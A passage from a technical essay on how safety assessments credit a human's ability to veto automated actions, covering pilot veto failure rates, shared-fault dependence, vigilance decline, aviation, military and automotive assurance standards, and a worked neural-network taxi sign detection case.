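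The closest field data again come from collision warnings. *TCAS RA Survey*, a survey of pilots, found that around 11% of advisories were not followed. The most common reason, given in 45% of these cases, was that the pilot had seen the other aircraft or was avoiding it by eye. These figures suggest that pilots overruled about 5% of advisories because of what they could see. If x were 0.05 in the descent example, false vetoes would cause 50 accidents where the target allows ten. This comparison is rough because the survey collected only 18 reasons and some of those pilots were probably right. Even so, it suggests that a claim of 0.002 would be hard to support.

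### Choosing u and x together

An assessor cannot choose low values for u and x independently, because both depend on how well pilots can tell wrong announcements from right ones. In the two-curve model from signal detection theory, pilots with a lower threshold for cancelling stop more wrong actions but also more right ones.

The example's values of 0.1 and 0.002 require the averages of the two curves to be about 4.2 standard deviations apart. The next table keeps x at 0.002 and shows the effect of weakening the pilots' evidence.

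| Distance between the curves, in standard deviations | Resulting u | Wrong descents allowed in 100 million hours | Relief compared with no veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.81 | 8.6 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 16 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 53 | 5.9 |
| 4.2 | 0.10 | 70 | 7.8 |

When the distance between the curves is two, the automation has to be slightly more reliable than it would with no veto. Moving the threshold hardly helps, since even the best threshold raises the limit only to 9.4. A second pressure gauge that the pilots can read quickly might help far more, because it would move the curves further apart.

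*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) uses the same theory to model people who check work with an automated aid. In one case, the aid fails and people checking alone detect 21.5% of errors if they accept false alarms on 5% of sound work, or 50.6% if they accept them on 20%. The higher false-alarm rate may be worthwhile for people reviewing software, who lose some time on each false alarm. But in the descent example, even a false-veto probability of 5% would exceed the target fivefold.

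### When the same fault misleads the pilots

So far, the sum assumes that the pilots' evidence is sound when the automation is wrong. Suppose instead that a share b of wrong actions comes from faults that also mislead the pilots, such as a failed sensor that supplies both the computer and the display. The pilots stop none of these, and they miss the others with probability u. The overall veto failure probability becomes:

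b + (1 − b)·u

If b and u are both 0.1, the result is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. The credit falls from 10 to about 5.3, and the limit in the example falls from 70 wrong descents to 37.

If better pilots cut u from 0.1 to 0.01, the credit would rise only from 5.3 to 9.2. Even perfect pilots would miss the share b, so the credit can never exceed 1/b. To claim a credit of 20, an assessor has to show that fewer than one wrong action in 20 has a cause that also misleads the pilots.

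Giving the shared faults their own limit can be clearer. The example allows seven accidents from wrong descents. If 70 wrong descents occur and a tenth of them come from shared faults, those seven use up the whole allowance, even if the pilots catch all the others. The engineers should therefore list the shared faults and estimate their rates directly, instead of guessing a percentage for b.

Nuclear analysts have for decades used equations from THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, to describe how one human error makes the next more likely. The 1983 THERP handbook sets five levels of dependence, each with its own equation. Yang and Park (2026) show in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that these are versions of a single equation with different values of b. The table applies the five equations to the descent example, with u at 0.1.

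| THERP level | b | Overall veto failure probability | Credit | Wrong descents allowed in 100 million hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.10 | 10 | 70 |
| Low | 1/20 | 0.145 | 6.9 | 48 |
| Moderate | 1/7 | 0.23 | 4.4 | 31 |
| High | 1/2 | 0.55 | 1.8 | 13 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 |

Under complete dependence, the pilots stop no wrong descents but still cancel some needed ones, so the limit is seven, lower than the nine allowed without a veto.

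The handbook gave no documented basis for these values of b and recommended revising them when data became available. According to Yang and Park, analysts have applied them unchanged for more than four decades. Yang and Park tried to estimate b from students who performed a reactor startup on a simulator. For one pair of actions, five of the 15 students failed the first and one of those five also failed the second, which gives a dependence of about 20%. The eight pairs in their example ranged from 20% to 100%. Each pair had only one or two joint failures, so the figures are very uncertain, but they do not support assuming 5% by default.

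In the same preliminary analysis, dependence was about 26 percentage points lower when the two actions used different areas of the interface. This may be a reason to put the pilots' independent reading on a separate display. The student data cover one human error following another, so applying THERP's levels to a pilot's error following a machine's is an analogy, and the numbers for that case need separate evidence.

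A simulator team could collect some. It would first measure u with wrong actions that leave the pilots' instruments working. It would then repeat the trial with the mixture of faults expected in service and measure the overall failure probability q. Solving the equation for b gives:

b = (q − u) / (1 − u)

If u were 0.1 and q were 0.28, b would be 0.2, and no amount of pilot training could raise the credit above five.

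Shared faults can also cause false vetoes, and an assessor who checks for shared faults only among wrong actions would miss these. In the Qantas depressurisation, the display kept showing normal-looking data while the cabin lost air. If one real pressure loss in 100 came with such a display and the pilots then always cancelled the descent, the false-veto probability would rise from 0.002 to about 0.012, and the example could no longer meet its target.

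### The credit changes when the automation improves

The calculation treats u as fixed and produces W. In practice, u also depends on W, because people are worse at finding errors they rarely see.

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal breast cancer screening over nine months, so that about 1% of all cases showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of the 14 radiologists later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. The false alarm rate was 27% in the laboratory and 20% in normal screening, but this difference was not statistically significant.

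Some of the gap may come from the change of setting, since the researchers could not run both conditions in the clinic. The radiologists also had no countdown. Still, a similar gap could affect a veto. In the example, a manufacturer that measured a u of 0.12 in a trial would allow 58 wrong descents. If u were 0.30 in service, about 17 of them would go ahead, and the total would be about 20 accidents, twice the target.

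People can also lose alertness quickly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people supervised an AI coding agent that sometimes introduced faults. When a hidden fault came immediately after a visible failure, participants found and fixed it in 12 of 24 tasks. When one correct task came in between, they did so in only one of 11. Those 11 tasks involved just six people, and overall, participants did no better after a visible failure than before one, but the result supports counting only each pilot's first wrong action in a trial. Participants also judged their own work poorly, rating their confidence at four or five out of five in 79% of the tasks where they missed a hidden fault.

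Aircraft systems have far lower error rates than the systems in any of these experiments. The review *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* reports that operators of systems that fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the possibility of errors and trust the system too much. That failure rate is close to the limit for the descent system without a veto.

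Staff's skill at detecting errors can also fade if they stop practising. In Gan and Gan's model, an organisation decides how much practice to give its staff, and a better automated checker makes practice seem less worthwhile. With the best checker, staff and machine together detect 99.3% of errors, against 86.8% with the worst. But the organisation with the best checker stops routine practice, so its staff detect only 21.5% of errors when the checker first fails, compared with 75.0% at the organisation with the worst. These figures are model results that illustrate the mechanism. For real evidence, Gan and Gan cite a study of colonoscopies performed without AI, in which doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures before their clinics introduced AI assistance and 22.4% afterwards. That study was observational and could not separate lost skill from other changes, such as a different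 mix of patients.

An assessor can deal with the circularity by repeating the calculation until the limit settles. In each round, the assessor uses the previous limit to work out what share of announcements would be wrong, then estimates u for that share. The values of u below are invented, and x stays at 0.002.

| Round | Share of announcements that are wrong | u at that share | New limit in 100 million hours |
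|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2, as in the trial | 0.10 | 70 |
| 2 | 1 in 15 | 0.20 | 35 |
| 3 | 1 in 30 | 0.25 | 28 |
| 4 | 1 in 37 | 0.26 | 27 |

The limit settles at about 27, so the veto relaxes the requirement by a factor of three, rather than the 7.8 in the first calculation. If pilots also cancelled fewer needed descents as errors became rarer, the final limit would be somewhat higher.

Keeping the automation slightly unreliable so that people stay alert helps meet a safety target only if the extra alertness prevents more harm than the extra errors cause. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people supervising unreliable automation still detected fewer failures than people doing the task manually. Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When better AI makes oversight harder* summarises research by the business professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon,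 who found that organisations may rationally prefer less reliable AI because paying people to stay vigilant becomes more expensive as errors become rarer.

Test cases can make errors seem more common without making the automation worse. Airports already insert false images of weapons into luggage scans, though mainly to train screeners and monitor their performance. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to find a letter T that appeared in 10% of displays. Adding 50 displays that all contained a T, with feedback after each, helped the students find more of the Ts in the original displays. In a second experiment with two targets, the benefit for each target depended on how often the test cases contained it. Practice with one kind of wrong descent may therefore do little to help pilots catch another kind. An airline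 would also have to run such tests in a simulator, because a false announcement in flight could be dangerous.

### The Bayesian framework for automation risk

A recent framework expresses a similar calculation in terms of expected loss. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, write:

expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

P(F) is the probability that the system fails on a decision. P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure causes harm at automation level A, and E[S | H] is the average severity of that harm. For a veto, P(F) corresponds to W and P(H | F, A) to u, except that the framework counts failures per decision instead of per hour.

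The product follows from assuming that harm occurs only when the system fails, that the chosen level of automation does not change the failure probability, and that nothing is lost when there is no harm. The framework also equates P(H | F, A) with the probability that a faulty output goes ahead, which assumes that a faulty output always causes harm once executed. This is the same simplification as setting h₁ to 1.

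The lending example shows what the framework leaves out. A bank makes 1,000 decisions a month, 3% of them faulty, and each harmful one costs $50,000. With high automation, 85% of the faulty decisions cause harm, and the expected loss is $1,275,000. When people review the larger loans, only 15% of the faulty decisions cause harm, and the expected loss falls to $225,000. After paying $100,000 for the reviewers, the bank is $950,000 better off.

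The calculation has no term for sound decisions that reviewers reject. If each wrongful rejection cost as much as a harmful fault, 19 a month, or 2% of the 970 sound decisions, would cancel the whole benefit. Turning away a good customer probably costs a bank much less than $50,000. But cancelling a needed emergency descent can kill as many people as making an unneeded one, so an aircraft assessor needs to include this term.

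The automation scale is also too coarse for a veto. Decision authority scores 0 if the human decides, 0.5 if the human approves and 1 if the system decides. The difficulty of overriding the system and the slowness of detecting failures get separate scores, and A is the highest of the three. A system that acts unless a pilot objects would presumably score 1 for decision authority, so A would be 1 however good the veto was.

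The framework adds severity and cost, which the accident formula lacks. If one wrong action would injure a passenger and another would destroy the aircraft, expected loss can give them different weights. The framework also includes a rule for dividing a budget between better automation and better oversight, which is to spend so that the last dollar on each reduces expected loss by the same amount. It updates the probability of harm as incident data accumulate, which would suit a u that is first estimated in a simulator and then revised from service records.

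Srivastava and Sah conclude that when failures are likely to cause harm, more of the budget should go to oversight. This does not follow from their formula alone, because the benefit of reducing one factor depends on the size of the other. In the descent example, removing ten wrong announcements prevents one accident if u is 0.1 and five if u is 0.5, so improving the automation is more valuable when oversight is weak. Spending on oversight is the better investment only if oversight is cheap enough to improve.

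The paper's main case is Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty software installation. The paper estimates that stronger oversight would have cut the expected loss to $74 million, and better testing to $45 million. It also infers a 98% failure probability from this one loss, although a single accident cannot establish how likely it was.

The paper presents the framework as theory and leaves testing to future work, which it says should use more than 500 incidents from several industries. It also acknowledges that the level of automation may affect the failure probability, for example by changing how carefully a company tests its software. Crediting a human veto creates such a link by design, because the credit allows the automation to be less reliable.

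## How standards turn human authority into an assurance level

The accident rate calculation gives a limit on wrong actions per flight hour, but developers of conventional software work to an assurance level rather than a rate. Aviation, defence and the car industry each have tables for choosing that level, and a human's ability to intervene may change which row or column applies.

### Two ways to count the same pilot

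One way to credit a human with reducing risk is to multiply probabilities, as process safety engineers do. The other is to argue that the failure belongs in a milder class because the human's intervention makes it less severe or gives the software less control.

Changing the class can relax the requirement far more, even though it needs no success rate for the pilot. The table adds the usual assurance levels to the aviation severity classes. The levels follow SAE ARP4754, an industry guideline that the FAA recognises.

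| Severity class | Target per flight hour | Usual assurance level | Effect of moving to the next milder class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | DAL A | Target 100 times looser |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | DAL B | Target 100 times looser |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | DAL C | Target 100 times looser |
| Minor | 10⁻³ | DAL D | No target |
| No safety effect | None | DAL E | |

Suppose that an unneeded emergency descent is hazardous if nobody stops it, which limits it to one per 10 million hours, and that pilots fail to stop one in ten. The automation may then announce one wrong descent per million hours. If an assessor instead classifies the wrong announcement as major because the pilots will cancel the descent, the limit would be one per 100,000 hours. Classifying it as minor would allow one per 1,000 hours, which is 10,000 times the original limit.

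The assessor can check such a change by calculating how often wrong descents get past the pilots. At one wrong descent per 100,000 hours, pilots who miss one in ten let through one per million hours, which is ten times the hazardous target. The move from hazardous to major is justified only if they miss no more than one in 100, and the move to minor only if they miss no more than one in 10,000. In general, the highest acceptable probability of veto failure is the stricter target divided by the looser one. Process safety rules would require a formal assessment to support a figure of one in 100 and would not accept one in 10,000 from any operator.

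The change of class also lowers the assurance level, in this case from B to C. Under DO-178C, the main guideline for aircraft software, the number of objectives falls only from 69 to 62, but the number that someone independent of the developer must check falls from 18 to 5. Tests at level B must exercise both outcomes of every decision in the code, while tests at level C need only execute every statement. Nobody can convert these differences into a reliable failure rate, so an assessor cannot show that the lower level matches the pilots' contribution.

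### What aviation regulators require of the crew

The certification rule for systems on large aeroplanes is section 25.1309 of the US regulations. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) amended it to standardise the criteria and was accompanied by an advisory circular on system design. The circular also carries out an instruction Congress passed after the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes to emphasise clear documentation of failure modes and pilots' response times.

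The circular counts a crew action as accomplished once specialists accept it, and EASA's equivalent guidance, AMC 25.1309, sets the action's probability of success at one. In the accident rate calculation, this would make the veto's probability of failure zero and its risk reduction credit infinite.

The outcome therefore depends on the specialists' judgement. The FAA expects the applicant to verify that the system provides the indication, that the crew will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to act successfully in time. Engineers, pilots and human factors specialists review these points, and complex situations may need simulator or flight tests.

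The first point is the hardest for a veto to meet, because the sensors and logic behind an indication must always detect the situation that calls for the crew's action. For a veto, that situation is a mistake by the automation. The announcement of a descent does not indicate such a mistake, but an alert that two pressure sensors disagree might.

The applicant also has to consider what happens if the crew act late or not at all. If the result is severe, the rule's requirements for warnings may apply, and losing the warning becomes a separate failure condition, which the FAA treats as major unless the applicant can show otherwise. Where an unannounced failure would be catastrophic, the combination of the failure and the loss of its warning must meet the 10⁻⁹ target. For example, if a sensor fault occurred once in 100,000 hours, the alert could be missing no more than once in 10,000 faults.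 Designers may also suppress alerts when reacting to them would be more dangerous than not knowing, such as during takeoff, and a veto that depends on a suppressed alert would be unavailable.

Credited actions must not require exceptional skill or strength or interfere with other safety tasks. The flight manual must include every action the applicant used to lower a severity class. The FAA also warns against overreliance on the crew.

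ARP4754 offers a different way to lower an assurance level. If two independently developed functions must both go wrong to cause a catastrophe, the developer can build both to level B, or one to level A and the other to a level as low as C. The scheme addresses development errors, and a pilot has no development process to grade, so it is hard to see how a veto could count as the second function. A separate computer that compares two pressure sensors and blocks an unneeded descent could fill that role. A manufacturer that wants a lower level for its descent function therefore has a better case if it adds an automatic monitor than if it adds a cancel button.

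Industry has been working on the missing success rates. In December 2024, a working group of aircraft manufacturers submitted GAMA's *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024) to the FAA, EASA and the Canadian and Brazilian regulators.

### EASA's limits on learned components

A manufacturer might want a trained neural network to decide whether the cabin is really losing pressure. EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (concept paper Issue 02, 2024) limits this in two ways. EASA does not currently expect to accept learned components that contain items at DAL A or B, and developers may not reduce the assurance level of items inside a learned component. The second limit seems to rule out, for example, building two networks to a lower level because each checks the other. EASA plans to revisit both limits as it gains experience.

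Because of the first limit, a single judgement about the pilots could decide whether the manufacturer can use the network at all. If an unneeded descent is classed as hazardous, the function normally needs DAL B and the network is not acceptable. If the applicant persuades EASA that the pilots' veto makes the descent only major, the level falls to C and the same network may qualify. The ban on reductions inside the learned component does not address this, because the pilots are outside that component.

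EASA has since published two drafts that are relevant to the limits. The first, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 from November 2025, proposes detailed specifications in response to the EU's AI Act. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA describes the proposal as "initially limiting the criticality level of AI systems". The proposal also rules out learning during operation. According to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a post on a drone regulation blog, it covers only EASA's levels 1 and 2, excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic, and grades the rest from AL2 to AL6.

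This may be a slight relaxation. In the existing guideline for air traffic software, AL2 corresponds to DAL B. If the new scale works the same way, a learned component could perform a function whose failure is hazardous, which was not expected to be allowed under Issue 02. An applicant should check this against the specifications before relying on it in a design.

A second notice should apply the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation. Bailey reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* that it would follow in 2026. EASA's list of its recent AI work for a conference that September included the first notice and Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, but no second notice. How the new limits will fit with 25.1309 is therefore still unsettled. An industry standard for machine learning in aircraft, ED-324/ARP6983, is due at the end of 2026, according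 to ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026).

Proposed Issue 03, the second draft, adds a way to lower the assurance level. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, an applicant who shows that an AI system makes operations safer overall could get a one-level reduction. An EASA board would decide each case. The reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failures or take the level below a set floor.

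This would give credit for the automation's benefit rather than for the human's ability to stop it. An automatic descent that rescues unconscious crews is an obvious candidate, but the applicant would have to subtract the cases where pilots cancel a descent that was needed. An applicant might also count the veto twice, first to lower the severity class from hazardous to major and then to make the overall benefit look larger. If EASA accepted both arguments and the floor permitted it, the level could fall from B to D.

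EASA's conference paper describes a more generous rule for AI tools that organisations use in their work. A tool may not need qualification, the formal process of showing that people can rely on it, if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without such a check, the organisation must qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. An engineer who recalculates every result before using it might meet the verification condition, but a pilot with 15 seconds and no second pressure reading would not.

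The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, would go further than EASA. It told Halldale that human operators must remain the sole decision-makers, and cautioned against rules that could give AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings. On that view, a learned system could propose a descent but could not treat the pilots' silence as approval to begin one. The drawback, as with any consent level, is that the system could not start the descent if the pilots were unconscious.

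### The military standard

The US Department of Defense uses *MIL-STD-882E* to assess the safety of its systems. For software, the standard considers severity, probability and how much control the software has over the hardware, as Whitford explains in a tutorial on the standard.

The standard sorts software into five control categories, based largely on whether a person or another safeguard has time to detect an error and intervene safely.

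| Control category | What the software does | What can stop an error |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Autonomous | Controls hardware | No planned and safe intervention is possible |
| 2: Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware, or displays information that an operator must act on immediately | Independent safeguards have time to detect the error and intervene |
| 3: Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another system must complete | Several independent safeguards cover each hazard |
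| 4: Influential | Supplies safety-related information for decisions | Avoiding an accident does not require the operator to act |
| 5: No safety impact | Has no control over safety-related hardware and supplies no such information | Nothing is needed |

A system with a usable veto would normally be in category 2, but it falls back to category 1 if the veto window is too short. A system at the consent level could reach category 3, but this category requires redundant safeguards in addition to human approval.

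The assessor then combines the category with the severity of the accident to find a software criticality index. Index 1 is the most demanding.

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2: Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3: Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4: Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5: No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

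At index 1, developers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. Index 2 drops the code analysis, and index 3 also drops the design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires no safety work on the software.

Suppose a ship's gun fires at an approaching object unless the operator cancels within eight seconds, and the object could be an airliner. Because the hazard is catastrophic, a working veto moves the software from category 1 to category 2 but leaves its index at 1, so the required rigour stays the same. Requiring the operator's approval before firing could change the index to 2, which requires less rigour, provided that the other safeguards exist.

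A veto changes the index only in the critical column, from 1 to 2. This column is narrower than it might seem, because the military definition of catastrophic includes a single death or a loss of $10 million. In civil aviation, a failure that kills a small number of passengers can be classed as hazardous, which is less severe than catastrophic. Most wrong actions by a weapon or a military aircraft could kill someone, so a veto would rarely change the index.

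Relying on the operator can even add work, because software that displays information for immediate action is itself in category 2. If the gun's operator needs a display to recognise an airliner, the display software also gets index 1.

Multiplying the software's failure probability by the operator's does not help much either. Smith, in a conference presentation on fault trees, describes a conservative practice in which the software's failure probability is set to one when no analysis or assurance supports a lower figure. If the operator then fails to stop one wrong shot in ten, the calculated probability of a wrong shot is 0.1 each time the situation arises. The developers therefore have to do the analysis or assurance work on the software before the operator's contribution can bring the risk near an acceptable level.

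### Controllability in cars

The car industry's main safety standard, ISO 26262, gives the human a more direct role in setting the assurance level. It grades each hazardous event in three ways:

- Severity (S) runs from S0 to S3, which covers life-threatening and fatal injuries.
- Exposure (E) describes how often the car is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous. E4, the highest class, includes situations that take up more than 10% of driving time.
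- Controllability (C) describes how well the driver or other people on the road can avoid the harm.

The three grades together determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. Events rated below A need only ordinary quality management.

Suppose a lane-keeping system wrongly steers towards oncoming traffic on a fast country road. A head-on collision could kill, so the severity is S3. Cars spend a lot of time on such roads, so the exposure is E4. The assurance level then depends on what drivers can do to avoid the collision.

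| Controllability | Drivers able to avoid the harm | Level for S3 and E4 | Target for random hardware failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3: difficult or impossible to control | Fewer than 90% | ASIL D | Below 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| C2: normally controllable | At least 90% | ASIL C | Below 10⁻⁷ per hour |
| C1: simply controllable | At least 99% | ASIL B | Below 10⁻⁷ per hour, as a recommendation |

If the motor can turn the wheel faster than most people can react, the event is C3 and the system needs ASIL D. If the manufacturer limited the motor's force so that at least nine drivers in ten could hold the car in its lane, the event would be C2 and the system would need ASIL C. A weaker motor that 99 drivers in 100 could easily resist would lower these to C1 and ASIL B. The driver here is overriding an action that has already begun, but the standard would treat a veto the same way.

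Road vehicle requirements are relaxed more closely in line with the human's contribution than aviation requirements are. If drivers fail one time in 100 instead of one time in ten, the requirement drops by one level. The hardware target loosens tenfold from ASIL D to C and stays the same from C to B, although other requirements become less strict. In aviation, moving down one severity class loosens the target a hundredfold, so a pilot would have to fail only one time in 100 to justify that step.

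The boundaries are still abrupt. The system needs ASIL D if 89% of drivers can avoid the collision but only ASIL C if 90% can, even though the drivers' failure probability barely changes, from 0.11 to 0.10. A manufacturer whose result is close to a boundary should report the uncertainty as well as the class.

ISO 26262 assumes drivers who hold a licence, are fit to drive and take due care. This is more optimistic than process safety practice, which considers inexperienced operators and the worst-case response time. It also limits how far a controllability rating applies to more automated cars. A driver with both hands on the wheel may easily resist a small steering error, whereas one whose car lets them read a book may not notice it in time. The manufacturer would have to reclassify the fault for the second driver, probably as C3.

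### What counts as proof

ISO 26262 is the only one of these three schemes that states a success rate for the human and suggests a way to test it. If 20 drivers face the fault and all of them cope, the standard accepts this as suitable evidence for C2. This evidence falls slightly short of the 90% that C2 requires. Since 0.85²⁰ is about 4%, the test shows with 95% confidence only that at least 85% of drivers can cope. As in a simulator trial of a veto, showing 90% would take 29 people, all succeeding, and showing 99% would take 299. The standard acknowledges that a test for C1 may not be feasible, so manufacturers tend to base this stronger claim on expert judgement.

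| Scheme | What an accepted claim changes | Evidence that the human will act |
|---|---|---|
| 25.1309 | Severity class, and with it the target and DAL | A verified indication, specialist review, tests in complex cases and an entry in the flight manual |
| MIL-STD-882E | Control category | Enough time and independent means to detect the error and intervene, with no set success rate |
| ISO 26262 | Controllability class, usually by one ASIL per class | At least 90% or 99% of drivers, with a test of about 20 drivers suggested for C2 |
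| Process safety rules, including IEC 61511 | Accident rate, normally by no more than a factor of ten | Independence, training, a response time budget and records that an outsider can check |

Suppose 29 people each face one unexpected wrong action and all stop it. This result supports a probability below 0.1 that a person would fail to stop such an action. In a car, it would be good evidence for C2 and one step down in ASIL. At a chemical plant, it would support the usual maximum credit of ten if the other conditions held. For a catastrophic hazard in a military system, it would not change the software index.

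Under 25.1309, the same trial could help persuade specialists that pilots will act as expected. They might then accept a milder severity class, which would loosen the target by a factor of 100, although the trial supports only a factor of 10. The guidance doesn't require a success rate, so the assessor has to notice this gap unaided.

In aviation, some of the evidence also comes from outside the aircraft's approval. According to the National Academies, separate FAA offices certify the aircraft, its pilots and its operation. A manufacturer that relies on pilots to recognise wrong descents needs training rules that ensure they can, and may have to settle this with several offices.

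Collecting evidence in normal service before approval is also difficult. In 2021, a company asked the FAA to let it carry commercial cargo in an aircraft with experimental automation, supervised from the ground and with a safety pilot on board ready to take over. The company argued that collecting enough data on separate test flights was unaffordable and that the data might not represent real operations. The FAA refused in 2022, and the aircraft still needed approval, even with a safety pilot on board.

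An assessor who has only simulator evidence would do best to set the severity class and the assurance level by what happens when nobody stops the wrong action. The assessor can then include the veto in the accident rate calculation, using the failure probability that the trial supports. This avoids turning a tenfold credit into a hundredfold one. However, the FAA and EASA guidance has no established method for using a pilot failure probability of 0.1, so the applicant should agree the method with the regulator before basing the design on it.

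## A worked aircraft case from hazard to detection error rate

The severity class also determines how accurate a neural network has to be. For an aircraft emergency braking system, Pai starts from the safety target and calculates the share of camera images in which the network may overlook a sign. The pilot affects the result through the choice of severity class and through the reaction time that the design allows.

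### The alert and the pilot

The system detects no-entry signs while an aircraft taxis. These signs mark places that aircraft must not enter, such as a one-way taxiway or a road that meets the taxiway. A forward-facing camera supplies images to a neural network, which classifies each one as containing a sign or not. If the network detects a sign in enough images, a controller warns the crew.

The controller can also apply the brakes by itself, but Pai assesses only the alert. Pilots are the main safeguard because they are supposed to see the signs and slow down. The alert helps if they are distracted. Pai therefore treats a lost or faulty alert as minor, with a target rate of 10⁻³ per flight hour.

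This rating assumes a limit on how often pilots miss signs, though nobody has to state it. Suppose that entering a prohibited area is classed as hazardous, with a target of 10⁻⁷. Rating the missing alert as minor is then justified only if pilots overlook no more than one in 10,000 of the signs that the alert misses. That rate is hard to achieve if pilots tend to miss the same signs as the camera.

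For example, pilots might miss one sign in 1,000 and the alert might miss one in 5,000. If these failures were independent, both would miss the same sign once in 5 million signs. But the signs that pilots miss may be the hardest to see. If the alert missed one in ten of those, both would miss the same sign once in 10,000 signs, which is 500 times as often.

The pilot's reaction time also limits how many images the network can use. The design assumes a top taxi speed of 30 knots, or about 15 metres per second, and detection from no more than 85 metres away. During the three seconds allowed for the pilot to react, the aircraft covers 46 metres, and it needs another 20 metres to stop. That leaves 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, for detecting the sign. The network has to process 12 images in that time, about ten a second. If the pilot took four seconds to react, there would be time for only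 two images.

A missing alert is a missed action, which a veto cannot correct. A veto could matter if the system braked by itself, because the system might brake for a sign that was not there. The three seconds now reserved for the pilot's reaction could then become a veto window. A pilot already looking ahead might cancel the braking in time, but the pilot in the earlier example of an announced turn needed six seconds to notice the error and press the button.

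### From the safety target to a miss rate

Pai takes the starting budget from *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of the same system. This budget allows the learned component to miss signs at a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight, about a tenth of what the target permits over an average four-hour flight. An aircraft meets two no-entry signs per flight on average, so Pai halves the budget to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation, which in effect lets the component miss one sign in 5,000.

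To use this budget, Pai includes the network's errors in a fault tree, a diagram that combines the probabilities of different causes. Fault trees for aircraft normally include hardware failures but leave out software errors. Pai also separates two failures that the earlier study had treated as one. An alert can be missing because the system is out of action, or because it is working but failed to detect the sign. The crew might notice the first failure but would have no reason to suspect the second.

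The component confirms a sign if at least six of the 12 images show a detection, so it fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more. If p is the probability of a miss in one image and the misses are independent, then:

probability of missing the sign = sum from i = 7 to 12 of C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ

Here C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. When p is 0.124, the result is 2 × 10⁻⁴, which uses up the whole budget. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin. By this calculation, a network that misses the sign in one image out of ten would give a component that misses one sign in 20,000, while the budget allows one in 5,000.

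The number of detections required is a design choice, and the table shows how it affects both kinds of error. The last column assumes, for illustration, that the network wrongly reports a sign in 5% of the images that contain none, and that these errors are again independent.

| Detections required out of 12 | Highest permitted miss rate per image | False confirmations per group of 12 images |
|---|---|---|
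| 5 | 0.17 | 1 in 5,400 |
| 6 | 0.124 | 1 in 90,000 |
| 7 | 0.08 | 1 in 2 million |

Requiring only five detections would allow a less accurate network but produce about 17 times as many false alerts as requiring six. Even with six, false alerts could be a problem, because a ten-minute taxi contains about 500 separate groups of 12 images. On these assumptions, the crew would get a false alert on about one taxi in 180. If the system braked automatically, each false alert would cause unnecessary braking. Pai leaves false detections to future work and acknowledges that the current requirements are too optimistic because they omit them.

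The developer also has to show that the network meets its requirement. Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a measured average is likely to be from the true one:

number of independent samples ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

In this formula, ε is the largest acceptable difference between the measured and true miss rates, and δ is an upper limit on the probability that the difference exceeds ε. Pai sets ε at 0.012, half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124, and δ at 0.001. These values give a test set of about 26,400 independent images.

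### Removing the pilot

Now suppose that nobody on board looks for signs and that missing one is hazardous. Pai does not calculate this case, but by the same method the target becomes 10,000 times stricter. If the component keeps its share of the target, its allowed error rate falls from 2 × 10⁻⁴ to 2 × 10⁻⁸, or one missed sign in 50 million.

| Severity of a missed sign | Target per flight hour | Budget for the component | Highest permitted miss rate per image |
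|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10⁻³ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.124 |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.061 |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.031 |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.016 |

The permitted miss rate falls only from 12.4% to 3.1%, so a developer might conclude that a network missing a quarter as often could replace the pilot.

Testing would be harder. If the developer kept the same proportional margin, the requirement would be a miss rate of about 0.025, and ε would shrink to 0.003. Pai chose δ to match the order of magnitude of the safety target, so δ would be 10⁻⁷ here. The test would then need about 930,000 independent images, 35 times as many as before.

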